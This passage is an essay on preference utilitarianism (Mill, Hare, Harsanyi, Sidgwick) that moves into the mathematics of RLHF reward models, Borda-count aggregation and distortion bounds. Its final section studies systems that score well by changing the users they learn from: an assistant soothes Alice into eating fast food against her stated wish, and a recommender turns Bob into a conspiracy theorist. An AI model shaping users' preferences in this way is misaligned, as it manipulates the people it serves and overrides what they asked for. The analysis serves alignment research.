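Other supposed cases are less convincing. Rawls imagined a man whose only wish is to count blades of grass in parks and on lawns, and many people feel that he can't be living well. Heathwood replies that lives can be better or worse in several ways. The man's life contains no achievement or excellence, but if he really wants nothing else, we would harm him by making him stop. Heathwood also argues that a terrorist who delights in hurting children outrages us partly because such a horrible person is doing so well. A theory that denied he was doing well couldn't explain that part of our outrage.

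The guilty man and Schwartz therefore give a preference utilitarian more reason to worry than the grass-counter does. Both know exactly what they are choosing and what they will lose by it, and a utilitarian who maximises the satisfaction of their informed preferences would count that loss as a benefit.

### Mill's proof

Suppose finally that Ann's informed preferences match her own good perfectly. She may know exactly how much Ben wants the brownie and still want it for herself. Several utilitarians have nevertheless argued that reflecting on one's own desires leads to the principle of utility.

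The best-known attempt is in Mill's *Utilitarianism*, and *Mill's Proof* (Mawson, 2002) quotes the central passage. Mill argues that the general happiness is desirable because each person desires his own. Each person's happiness is a good to that person, and "the general happiness therefore ...". Critics have found two mistakes. Mill seems to move from "people desire it" to "it is worth desiring", although people can desire things that are not worth having. He also seems to move from each person desiring his own happiness to everybody desiring the happiness of all, but if Ann wants only her own happiness and Ben wants only his, neither wants the happiness of both.

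One could repair the second step by assuming that Ann's happiness is good from everyone's point of view, not just good for her. Ben's happiness would be good in the same way, and it would be natural to conclude that both together are better than either alone. But that assumption is the main thing an egoist denies, and it does not follow from Ann's desire for her own happiness.

Mawson defends a different reading, which he admits may not be what Mill had in mind. On this reading, Mill is trying to prove only that it is reasonable to follow the principle of utility, not that utilitarianism is true. The argument is that people ultimately seek only their own happiness, and the best way to get it is to promote everyone's. This argument is valid, and it does start from what people want. Mawson adds that people would promote the general happiness most wholeheartedly if they forgot that they had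 started doing it for themselves.

The premise that goes beyond desire is now a prediction that following the principle of utility will make a person happier than any other policy would. This is probably true of many small kindnesses. It is much harder to believe of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, or of a rich man who would have to give away most of his money to follow the principle.

### Hare's argument from other people's positions

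R. M. Hare thought that the logic of the word "ought" could do what Mill's prediction could not. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, illustrates the argument with a lecturer who has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary. It is a lovely day and he would like to cycle to the office, with a strength of 4. The students are already waiting and would like him to drive, John with a strength of 3 and Mary with a strength of 2. The argument goes as follows:

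1. If the lecturer judges that he ought to cycle, he prescribes cycling for every situation exactly like this one, including imaginary situations in which he is John or Mary.
2. He therefore has to imagine being John, with John's character and desires as well as John's long wait, and then do the same for Mary.
3. Anyone who fully knows what he would want in another position must now want the same thing, equally strongly, to happen if he is in that position. So he acquires a preference of strength 3 against cycling if he is John, and one of strength 2 against cycling if he is Mary.
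4. All three preferences are now his own, and he can weigh them as he would weigh any conflicting wishes: 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. He ought to drive.

Step 3 is doubtful. A man may know that if he were a sadist he would want to hurt people, without now wanting his sadistic self to be allowed to hurt them. But the students' wishes are reasonable, so we can grant step 3 here. Rabinowicz concentrates on a gap before step 4. The lecturer wants to cycle in the actual situation, and wants the lecturer to drive in two imaginary situations. These preferences do not conflict, because cycling to work today frustrates no preference about what should happen if he were John.

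Hare answered that a moral judgement has to be the same for all three positions, so the lecturer should try extending each preference to the other positions and see which survives. This works with two people, because the stronger preference survives. With three, it gives the wrong result for a utilitarian. The wish to cycle, with a strength of 4, outweighs both John's opposition (3) and Mary's (2) because it is compared with each in a separate situation. A utilitarian would add John's and Mary's opposition together, and the total of 5 would outweigh the wish to cycle.

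Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried to fill the gap by treating the lecturer's preferences as a point in space, (4, −3, −2). He has to move to a point where all three numbers are equal, and should change his preferences as little as possible. If he measures the change by straight-line distance, the nearest such point is (−1/3, −1/3, −1/3), where each number is the average of the original three. The average is negative, so he drives, as a utilitarian would recommend.

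But other ways of measuring the change give different results. Suppose the preferences are 6, 0 and −3. The total is positive, so a utilitarian favours the action, and the straight-line method gives the same result. If the lecturer instead adds up how far each number moves, the nearest point is 0 in every position, even if the 6 were 600. Rabinowicz admits that he doesn't know why the straight-line measure should be the right one. Its use is especially puzzling because it gives extra weight to large changes, which looks like a concern for fairness that utilitarians don't share.

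Daniel Elstein suggested a simpler repair, in which the lecturer turns each preference into a provisional moral judgement about all three positions before weighing anything. Each position then has a preference of strength 4 in favour and preferences of strength 3 and 2 against, so the preferences do conflict, and they add up to −1 in each position.

This gets the arithmetic right, but it also shows where the argument relies on more than desire. The lecturer has to judge every position in the same way because he is making a moral judgement, not because he wants to. If he decides to cycle without claiming that he ought to, he can understand the students' impatience perfectly and still keep his three preferences.

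### Personal and moral preferences

In his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, Harsanyi holds that each person has two sets of preferences. Personal preferences guide everyday behaviour and give extra weight to the person's own interests and those of family and friends. Moral preferences are the ones people have in the "possibly very rare" moments when they force themselves to be impartial, and by definition they give everyone's interests equal weight.

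Harsanyi gives the example of a millionaire who prefers capitalism because he is rich under it and would be a badly paid official under socialism. This is a reasonable personal preference but not a moral judgement. To make a moral judgement, the millionaire has to choose as if he had an equal chance of being anyone, like the observer in Harsanyi's second argument for utilitarianism. He will then prefer the society with the higher average utility.

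Suppose there are ten people, one of them a millionaire. Under capitalism the millionaire has a utility of 90 and the other nine have 30 each, so the average is 36. Under socialism everyone has 40. The millionaire personally prefers capitalism, because his own utility is 90 rather than 40, but morally prefers socialism, because the average is 40 rather than 36. He can have both preferences with full information and no errors of reasoning.

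Harsanyi goes beyond the millionaire's desires by asking him to choose as if he had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. The millionaire knows who he is, but Harsanyi asks him to disregard this because it is morally irrelevant. Impartiality alone doesn't determine the result either. If the other nine had 36 each under capitalism, the average would rise to 41.4 and Harsanyi's chooser would switch to capitalism. Rawls used a similar thought experiment but judged societies by their worst-off members. By that rule socialism would still be better, because the worst-off would have 40 under socialism and 36 under capitalism. Harsanyi considered Rawls's rule highly irrational, but their dispute is about how to choose under uncertainty, and the millionaire's own wants don't settle it.

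Brandt's argument from rational desire to utilitarian morality has a similar gap. He argued that people whose desires had survived cognitive psychotherapy would choose to live under a broadly utilitarian moral code. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* contends that they would choose it mainly because of benevolence they have independently of the therapy. If so, a selfish person could go through the therapy and come out with well-informed selfish desires.

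### Sidgwick's unresolved conflict

Sidgwick, a utilitarian, had seen this problem in the nineteenth century. After examining the main ways people decide what to do, he concluded that it is reasonable for a person to seek her own greatest happiness and also reasonable for her to seek everyone's. He could not prove that these two aims always require the same actions. They would if a just God rewarded people for doing their duty, but Sidgwick did not think ethics could establish that such a God exists. He called this conflict the dualism of practical reason and never resolved it.

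Nakano-Okuno set out in *Sidgwick and Contemporary Utilitarianism* (2011) to show how later utilitarians had overcome the difficulties Sidgwick left, but she concluded that none of them could match him. She finds that internal conflicts remain even after Brandt's attempt to reconcile self-interest with the general good.

Sidgwick's conclusion fits the millionaire's case better than any of the arguments meant to replace it. More facts about the two societies would only confirm that one is better for him and the other better on average. He could ask which preference he would rather act on, but a selfish man and a generous one would answer differently, and neither would be mistaken about the facts. A legislator who promised to give him what he would want after reflection would still have to decide which of his two preferences to count.

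## What a model learns from stated preferences

Someone who only sees which society the millionaire picks can't tell whether he acted on his personal preference or his moral one. Developers who train AI systems on people's choices face the same uncertainty and mostly leave it unresolved. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 frequently cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define. Those preferences are usually choices between two pieces of text.

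### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can already write fluent answers, and it has three steps:

1. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses the better one. Developers collect many such choices from many raters.
2. Developers train a reward model to give each answer a score, *r*, so that the scores predict the raters' choices.
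3. They adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The second step relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In this model, the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

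If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73 per cent, a lead of 2 to 88 per cent and a lead of 4 to 98 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to produce the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The loss for each comparison is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the answer that the rater chose. The loss is 0.13 if *p* was 0.88 and 2.13 if *p* was 0.12, so confident mistakes increase the loss most.

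In the third step, developers maximise the average score minus λ times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. In the ideal case, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(*r*/λ), where *r* is its score. When λ is small, even a slight lead in score makes an answer much more common. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula, so most of the results below apply to it too.

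### What the score measures

The score *r* is a utility only in the economists' sense of a number that represents preferences, so treating it as a measure of welfare requires further argument. A rater comparing two answers to a stranger's question about chest pain is presumably judging which would be better for the stranger, so her choice may have nothing to do with her own good.

As with utilities from gambles, the zero of the scale is arbitrary. This doesn't affect training, because the predicted choices and the third step both depend only on differences in score between answers to the same prompt. But a score of 7 doesn't mean that an answer is any good, and comparisons within each prompt give no reason to think that a person whose answer scored 7 was better served than someone with a different question whose answer scored 3.

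The spread of the noise in people's choices sets the unit of utility. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the usual derivation, in which each rater has a utility for each answer and random noise is added to it when they choose. If the noise has a particular shape, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the exact probability of choosing A over B. If Ann would choose A over B 88 times in 100, she prefers it by 2 units. She may be this consistent because the choice matters to her, or only because she is paying attention or B has an obvious but trivial spelling mistake.

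Pooling raters on this scale assumes that equal noise means equal stakes. Suppose two groups of the same size care equally about a choice between A and B. The first prefers A and chooses it 95 per cent of the time. The second prefers B but is tired after a long shift, and chooses it only 65 per cent of the time. The pooled probability of choosing A is (0.95 + 0.35)/2 = 0.65, so the fitted reward is 0.62 higher for A than for B, even though the two groups have equal stakes.

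One response is to estimate how consistent each rater is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each rater a parameter β, which is larger for raters whose choices follow the underlying scores more closely. This works well if the raters agree about the answers and differ only in how careful they are. If their utilities differ too, doubling a rater's β and halving her utilities leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the comparisons can't be used to tell whether she is careful or has strong preferences.

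A rater may also have no settled preference to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' responses reflect stable preferences to a degree that depends on the task, the content and the rater, and that researchers do not yet have tools to measure that degree for a given response.

### Pooling raters who disagree

Now suppose that every rater has stable preferences and that one unit means the same for all of them. Pooling can still go wrong. Say that 60 per cent of raters prefer A by 2 units and 40 per cent prefer B by 4:

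| Raters | Preference | Contribution to the average | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A by 2 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for A | 0.88 |
| 40% | B by 4 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for B | 0.02 |
| **All** | | **B by 0.4** | **0.54** |

B has the higher average utility, so a utilitarian who accepted these units would choose B. But a rater picked at random chooses A 54 per cent of the time, because 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.02 ≈ 0.54, so the fitted reward is 0.14 higher for A than for B. This difference is small, but if λ is 0.1 and the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model will give A about four times as often as B.

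The error arises because the curve σ flattens out. Someone who prefers B by 4 units instead of 2 chooses it 98 per cent of the time instead of 88, so doubling the strength of a preference changes the data only slightly. Even if the minority preferred B by 400 units, the pooled probability of choosing A would still be 0.53.

More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because raters would also choose A 54 per cent of the time in a population where everybody preferred A by 0.14. In that population, A really would have the higher average. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that unless the curve is a straight line, two populations can choose A equally often and still differ in average utility.

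*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains an assistant for college applicants and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US government programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the assistant learns to leave the grant out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

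### The Borda count

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled training implicitly applies the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. Given unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score, the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as their Borda counts.

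The mathematics is older than RLHF, and Halpern and colleagues trace its central identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The proof is short:

1. When the loss is as low as possible, no small change to A's score can lower it further. This is true only if the average probability that the formula gives to A's winning equals the average rate at which A actually wins.
2. The rate at which A actually wins, averaged over its rivals, is its Borda count.
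3. Against the same set of rivals, an answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted rate of winning. So the answer with the higher score is also the one with the higher Borda count.

The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others dislike. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, illustrate this with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader:

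| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average utility** | **1.33** | **1** | **1.33** |

The medium summary has the lowest average. But two of the three types prefer it in each pairing, so it beats each of the others in 50.3 per cent of comparisons and has the highest Borda count. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion".

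The ranking also depends on which answers developers compare. In another of the paper's examples, half the raters give answers X, Y and Z utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. Y has the highest average utility and narrowly beats X, but X beats Z more often than Y does (57 per cent against 52). Raising Z's share of the answers that developers sample from 2 to 4 per cent moves X from below Y to above it in the ranking, even though nobody's preferences have changed and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

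Adding close paraphrases of Z has much the same effect as sampling Z more often. The proposal to compare people's gains by counting places in their rankings has the same defect, because describing an outcome more finely changes the totals. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but someone has to decide which answers are similar.

To see how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated each political group's utilities from how often its members chose each option. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the top option for 136. The study is good evidence that the ranking is unstable, but weaker evidence about which option had the highest average utility, because the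 estimates again treat a group's consistency as a measure of how much its members care.

Pooling works under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by average utility if raters' departures from the average are random and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every answer. This may be roughly true when raters share a standard and differ mainly through inattention, as when they check which of two sums is correct. The condition fails for the Pell Grant because the grant matters far more to some applicants than to others.

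### How much average utility pooling can lose

An answer that falls short of the best average utility might still be good enough. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss as "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a model could achieve to the average utility it does achieve. A distortion of 1 means the model always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of that.

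They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is σ(β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))), with the same β for everybody. If each person makes only one comparison, then with enough possible answers no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, at which people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1 per cent of the time. The bound is then about 2.34, so the best method can guarantee only 43 per cent of the achievable average.

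The proof uses a population like this one. For 2.3 per cent of people, one special answer has a utility of 1 and all the others have 0. For everyone else, the special answer has a utility of 0 and the others have 0.01. When the special answer is compared with another, the first group chooses it almost every time, while everyone else chooses the other answer only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every answer wins half of its comparisons against every other. The special answer therefore can't be distinguished from the others in the data, even though its average utility is 0.023 and theirs is about 0.0098.

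RLHF can do worse than the bound. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 5.5 when β is 4.6. For large β, this distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the best possible. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially in β.

Suppose that most people like answer *c* best, like *a* a little and get nothing from *b*, while a tiny minority likes only *b*. Raters nearly always compare *a* or *b* with *c*, and hardly ever compare *a* with *b*. Since *a* nearly always loses to *c*, the minority's few choices of *b* over *c* can be enough to give *b* a higher score than *a*. If the original model almost never produced *c*, the penalty for departing from that model prevents the trained model from switching to *c*. It then produces *b* rather than *a*, even though hardly anyone likes *b*.

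Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible bound, with or without the penalty. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons, averaged over raters, instead of giving each answer a score. This avoids the problem with *c*, but the method still can't use information that the comparisons lack. In the example with 60 and 40 per cent of raters, A beats B 54 to 46, so Nash learning also chooses A.

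These figures depend on a zero point that comparisons don't provide. Adding 1 to everybody's utility for every answer wouldn't change anyone's choices, but it would raise the averages from 0.023 and 0.0098 to 1.023 and 1.0098, and the ratio between them would fall from 2.34 to 1.01. The bounds still show that methods differ in how much they can lose. But we can read a distortion of 2.34 as a loss of more than half of what people could have had only if a utility of 0 means an answer is worth nothing to them.

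### Utilitarian training as a linear problem

If developers estimate each person's preferences separately instead of pooling them, they then have to combine the estimates. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is fairly simple if each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features.

In a simple example, Ann gives detail a weight of 3 and friendliness a weight of 1, while Ben gives them −1 and 2. Compared with choosing between answers at random, a model's choices raise detail by 0.2 on average and lower friendliness by 0.1. Wojtowicz and colleagues call the pair (0.2, −0.1) the model's impact. Ann gains 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5 and Ben loses 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the total gain is 0.1.

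The impacts that models can achieve form a convex shape with flat sides. Each person's welfare, and any weighted sum of people's welfare, is a linear function of the impact. Finding the utilitarian model therefore means finding the point of the shape that lies furthest in the direction of people's average weights. A developer can also add limits, such as a rule that nobody may do worse than with random choices. That rule would exclude the model in the example because it leaves Ben worse off than random choices would.

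The same mathematics shows that if an RLHF model chooses between answers with the probabilities that pooled training produces, the effect is the same as picking a rater at random for each question and giving the answer that rater chose. A rater who cares a great deal then has no more influence than one who barely cares, though this seems a fair way to share influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a related method, which picks a person at random and does what she really prefers, achieves almost none of the possible welfare in the worst case.

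Researchers tested several methods on people's actual choices about kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and language model answers. In the language model dataset, which had 2,387 raters, RLHF, the utilitarian optimum and the random-person method all left some people worse off than random choices would have. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare prevented this but lowered the average, mostly because accommodating a few people's preferences reduced the welfare of others. In the choices about kidneys and food, people differed more in how strong their preferences were than in what they preferred. Across the four datasets, the random-person method lost only a limited part of the possible welfare.

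The results suggest that the worst cases may be uncommon in practice, but the welfare figures have the same weakness as the Pew estimates. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry model to each person's own choices, so someone who answered consistently got large weights and someone who answered carelessly got small ones. Some of the differences in preference strength may therefore be differences in attention. To justify using a weighted sum, they cite Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which does not specify what the weights should be.

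### Asking more and serving groups separately

Defenders of preference learning can reply that most of these losses occur because developers choose to discard information. Developers pool comparisons without recording who made them, and recording a little more information can make a large difference.

Suppose each rater in the 60–40 example answers the question twice, and her slips are independent. About 47 per cent of raters will choose A both times (0.6 × 0.88², plus a very small contribution from the minority). If everybody preferred A by 0.14, the figure would be only 29 per cent. Pairs of answers therefore distinguish these two populations, which single answers could not do. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much raters disagree, then correct the training for it. Halpern and colleagues report similar results for raters who choose the best of three answers, but rely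 on assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

If developers know which type each rater belongs to, they can train a separate reward model for each type and take a weighted average of the scores. In the example, one model would recover a preference for A of 2 and the other a preference for B of 4, and the weighted average would correctly favour B by 0.4.

Another method uses only the comparisons on which every type of rater agrees. Take a panel of five, three of whom prefer A by 2 and two of whom prefer B by 4. When all five make the same choice, they choose B 88 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same probability for the panel's total preference, which is 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2 in favour of B. But all five agree only about once in 540 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, a method that trains the language model directly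 can reliably find the best average only if it discards every comparison on which the types disagree. They tested the idea with three invented types of rater who preferred different lengths of text. A reward model trained on pooled choices matched the true average 89.6 per cent of the time, and one trained on unanimous choices matched it 93.9 per cent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by how helpful the answers were and half by how harmless. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. Scoring answers by the bottom of the predicted range reduced this to 13 per cent, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness. This is a sensible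 way to avoid dangerous answers, but it does not maximise average utility, because it penalises any answer on which the judgements are divided.

Other researchers try to measure strength of preference directly. Halpern and colleagues mention the time a rater takes to decide, which can give some information about how strongly she prefers one answer. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asks raters how much they would be willing to pay, but their answers depend on their wealth as well as how much they care. Ratings have a similar problem. *PEBS* (2026) notes that some raters use most of a scale from 0 to 100 and others use only a small part of it.

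Developers may not need to average preferences if a model can give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe a method for tailoring answers to groups that may overlap, such as older users and expert users, using only one comparison from each person. It matches the best possible distortion bound within every group at once. When nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

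A test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate comparisons. For the worst-off group, average distortion was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with Nash learning, which drew everyone's coffee from the same probability distribution. Choosing a coffee uniformly at random gave 1.12, so this group did better with a random choice than with Nash learning from pooled preferences.

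This is a strong defence where people can have different things, as when an assistant recommends coffee. But the groups have to be informative about what their members want. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the old bound still applies if they aren't. The defence is also limited because some decisions need one answer for everybody. A hospital with one kidney can't give it to two patients, and a developer may not want a model's account of vaccine safety to depend on who is asking.

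### What perfect data would leave unsolved

Some failures are statistical. A reward model may be inaccurate about answers that raters seldom compared, which more comparisons would fix. Its raters may also be unlike the people who will use the system, which a more representative sample of raters would fix. A related failure comes from the reward model's limited flexibility. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that if scores must be a weighted sum of fixed features, the trained model can rank answer B above answer A even when every rater prefers A, because the weights that best fit all the other comparisons get this one wrong. More data of the same kind won't fix this, but a more flexible reward model can.

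If the comparisons are anonymous, even unlimited data does not remove the Borda ranking or the distortion bounds. Both problems come from the kind of data collected, and developers can reduce them by linking comparisons to raters or groups.

The unit and zero of each rater's utilities would still be arbitrary even if a developer knew the exact probability of every choice the rater might make. Without a common zero, some moral rules can't be applied to the data at all. Suppose Ann's utilities for answers A and B are 5 and 3, and Ben's are 1 and 4. Under a rule that favours the worst-off person, B is better, because the lowest utility is 3 with B and 1 with A. If we add 10 to both of Ben's utilities, his choices stay the same, but A is now better under that rule. The sum is higher for B either way. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that only weighted sums give a ranking that doesn't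 depend on the arbitrary zeros, and they take this as a reason to maximise average utility. But the result shows only that comparisons can't support other rules, not that those rules are wrong. The sum also depends on each person's unit, which comparisons don't supply either.

Finally, the rater who compares answers about chest pain may have a clear and strong preference, but hold it for the stranger's sake. If a developer adds her preference to the stranger's own, the total counts the stranger's benefit twice. Ng made the same objection to Harsanyi's informed preferences.

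## Systems that change the preferences they learn from

Methods for learning from comparisons usually assume that people's preferences stay the same while a model learns them. But reading a chatbot's answers or watching recommended videos can change what people want, and the same people provide the ratings and clicks used for training. A system trained to satisfy preferences can therefore score well by shifting people's preferences toward what it already produces, as well as by satisfying the preferences they started with.

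Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training, soothing people's worries about their health satisfied them more than urging them to eat well. The assistant therefore soothes Alice. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

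This can happen without any developer intending it, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whether it scored well by satisfying a preference or by changing one. The assistant does gradually what Zinke's preference adjustment machine does all at once. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) concludes that people's choices become poor evidence of their welfare when the systems that respond to their wants also help to produce those wants.

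Ratings can mislead even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to send her sister an angry message. She may like being told she is right and rate the reply highly, then think much worse of the advice a week later, when her sister has stopped speaking to her. Developers usually see only the rating she gave at the time.

### A reward that depends on a changing person

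Engineers often describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The aim is to maximise the total reward. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s*′ is now

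*R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′),

and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, with probabilities

*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*).

A person in one cognitive state can have views about what should happen to her in another. There may then be no course of action that is best according to all of her possible reward functions.

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His evaluations are:

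| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants it always to show him the material, even if he loses interest. Suppose he starts in his natural state and the system takes three steps. The total reward depends on which Bob does the evaluating:

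| Preferences that count | Do nothing three times | Show conspiracy theories three times |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 | −300 |
| Current at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final | 30 | 300 |

If current preferences count, converting Bob scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one. Over *H* steps the total is 100*H* − 200, compared with 10*H* for leaving him alone, so converting him scores higher when *H* is at least 3. If final preferences count, converting him scores higher even with a single step, because once converted he approves of what the system did.

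The choice of which preferences to count resembles the one facing the father in Brandt's birthday present example, except that the father could not control what his son would come to want. Counting current preferences follows Heathwood's rule that a desire counts only while the person has it, and this gives a system a reason to produce whichever desires are easiest to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods roughly correspond to these objectives. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over a long period uses current preferences, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Fitting a reward model once and then using it to train a system over long conversations is closer to using initial preferences. Ordinary RLHF resembles the use of final preferences, because raters judge an answer after it may have flattered or persuaded them. The last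 comparison is loose, since one short answer seldom changes what a rater wants, but it explains why training can reward persuasiveness.

Training systems to plan only a short way ahead does not solve the problem. Clickbait gets more clicks today but leaves users disillusioned, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it and one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. But longer planning also lets a system benefit from slower kinds of influence. The paper proves this for a simple setting with two cognitive states and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's average reward after the change can be higher than the best average possible without it, a system that maximises current preferences over a long enough period will always make the change.

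### What eight objectives permit

Using initial preferences protects Bob, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have kept him one and would have drawn him back in if he began to lose interest. Using initial preferences can also lead a system to change someone. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. A system that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he will rate every later step at −10.

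Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The table shows what each recommends when Bob starts in his natural state and Derek starts with his ambition:

| Objective | What it maximises | Converts Bob? | Pushes Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Reward by the person's first preferences | No | Yes |
| Current | Reward by the preferences at each step | Yes | No |
| Final | Reward by the person's last preferences | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
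| Myopic | Reward at the present step only | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | Reward by the preferences the person would have had without the system | No | Yes |
| Constrained | Reward by current preferences, without altering how they would have developed | No | No |
| Privileged | Reward by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Unanimous | Improvements that none of the person's possible selves rates as worse than doing nothing | No | No |

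The constrained and unanimous objectives leave both men alone without requiring a designer to decide which preferences are correct. But the paper shows the drawback of this caution by applying Bob's numbers to a different case. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energised, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would think the nudge does her good. But the constrained and unanimous objectives leave her on the couch, and the current-preference objective gets her exercising only through the same calculation that would convert Bob.

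The two cases are mathematically identical, so no rule that uses only these numbers can treat them differently. This is the paper's most important result for a preference utilitarian. Broome had argued that something other than preferences must determine how to combine different people's preferences, and the same is true of combining the preferences one person might come to have.

A defender of informed preferences could reply that the numbers leave out a relevant fact. Bob's new preferences presumably depend on false beliefs, while Diana's need not. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the two cases, but they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information in practice. The reply also doesn't help with Derek, whose ambition doesn't depend on a mistake about how happy poetry would make him.

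The totals also assume that a unit means the same to both Bobs. If Bob in his natural state knew how the system would use his answers, he could rate the conspiracy theories at −1,000 to protect himself, and Bob the conspiracy theorist could raise his own ratings in response. The examples are invented, so they show that each objective can fail or be too cautious, but not that this happens often. It may also be unclear what "doing nothing" means for a social media feed, which has to show posts in some order.

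### What people click and what they say they want

Most social media companies rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely users are to click on, reply to or linger over them. This treats a user's behaviour as evidence of what she wants, though she might say she wants something else if asked.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement algorithm would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in a random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

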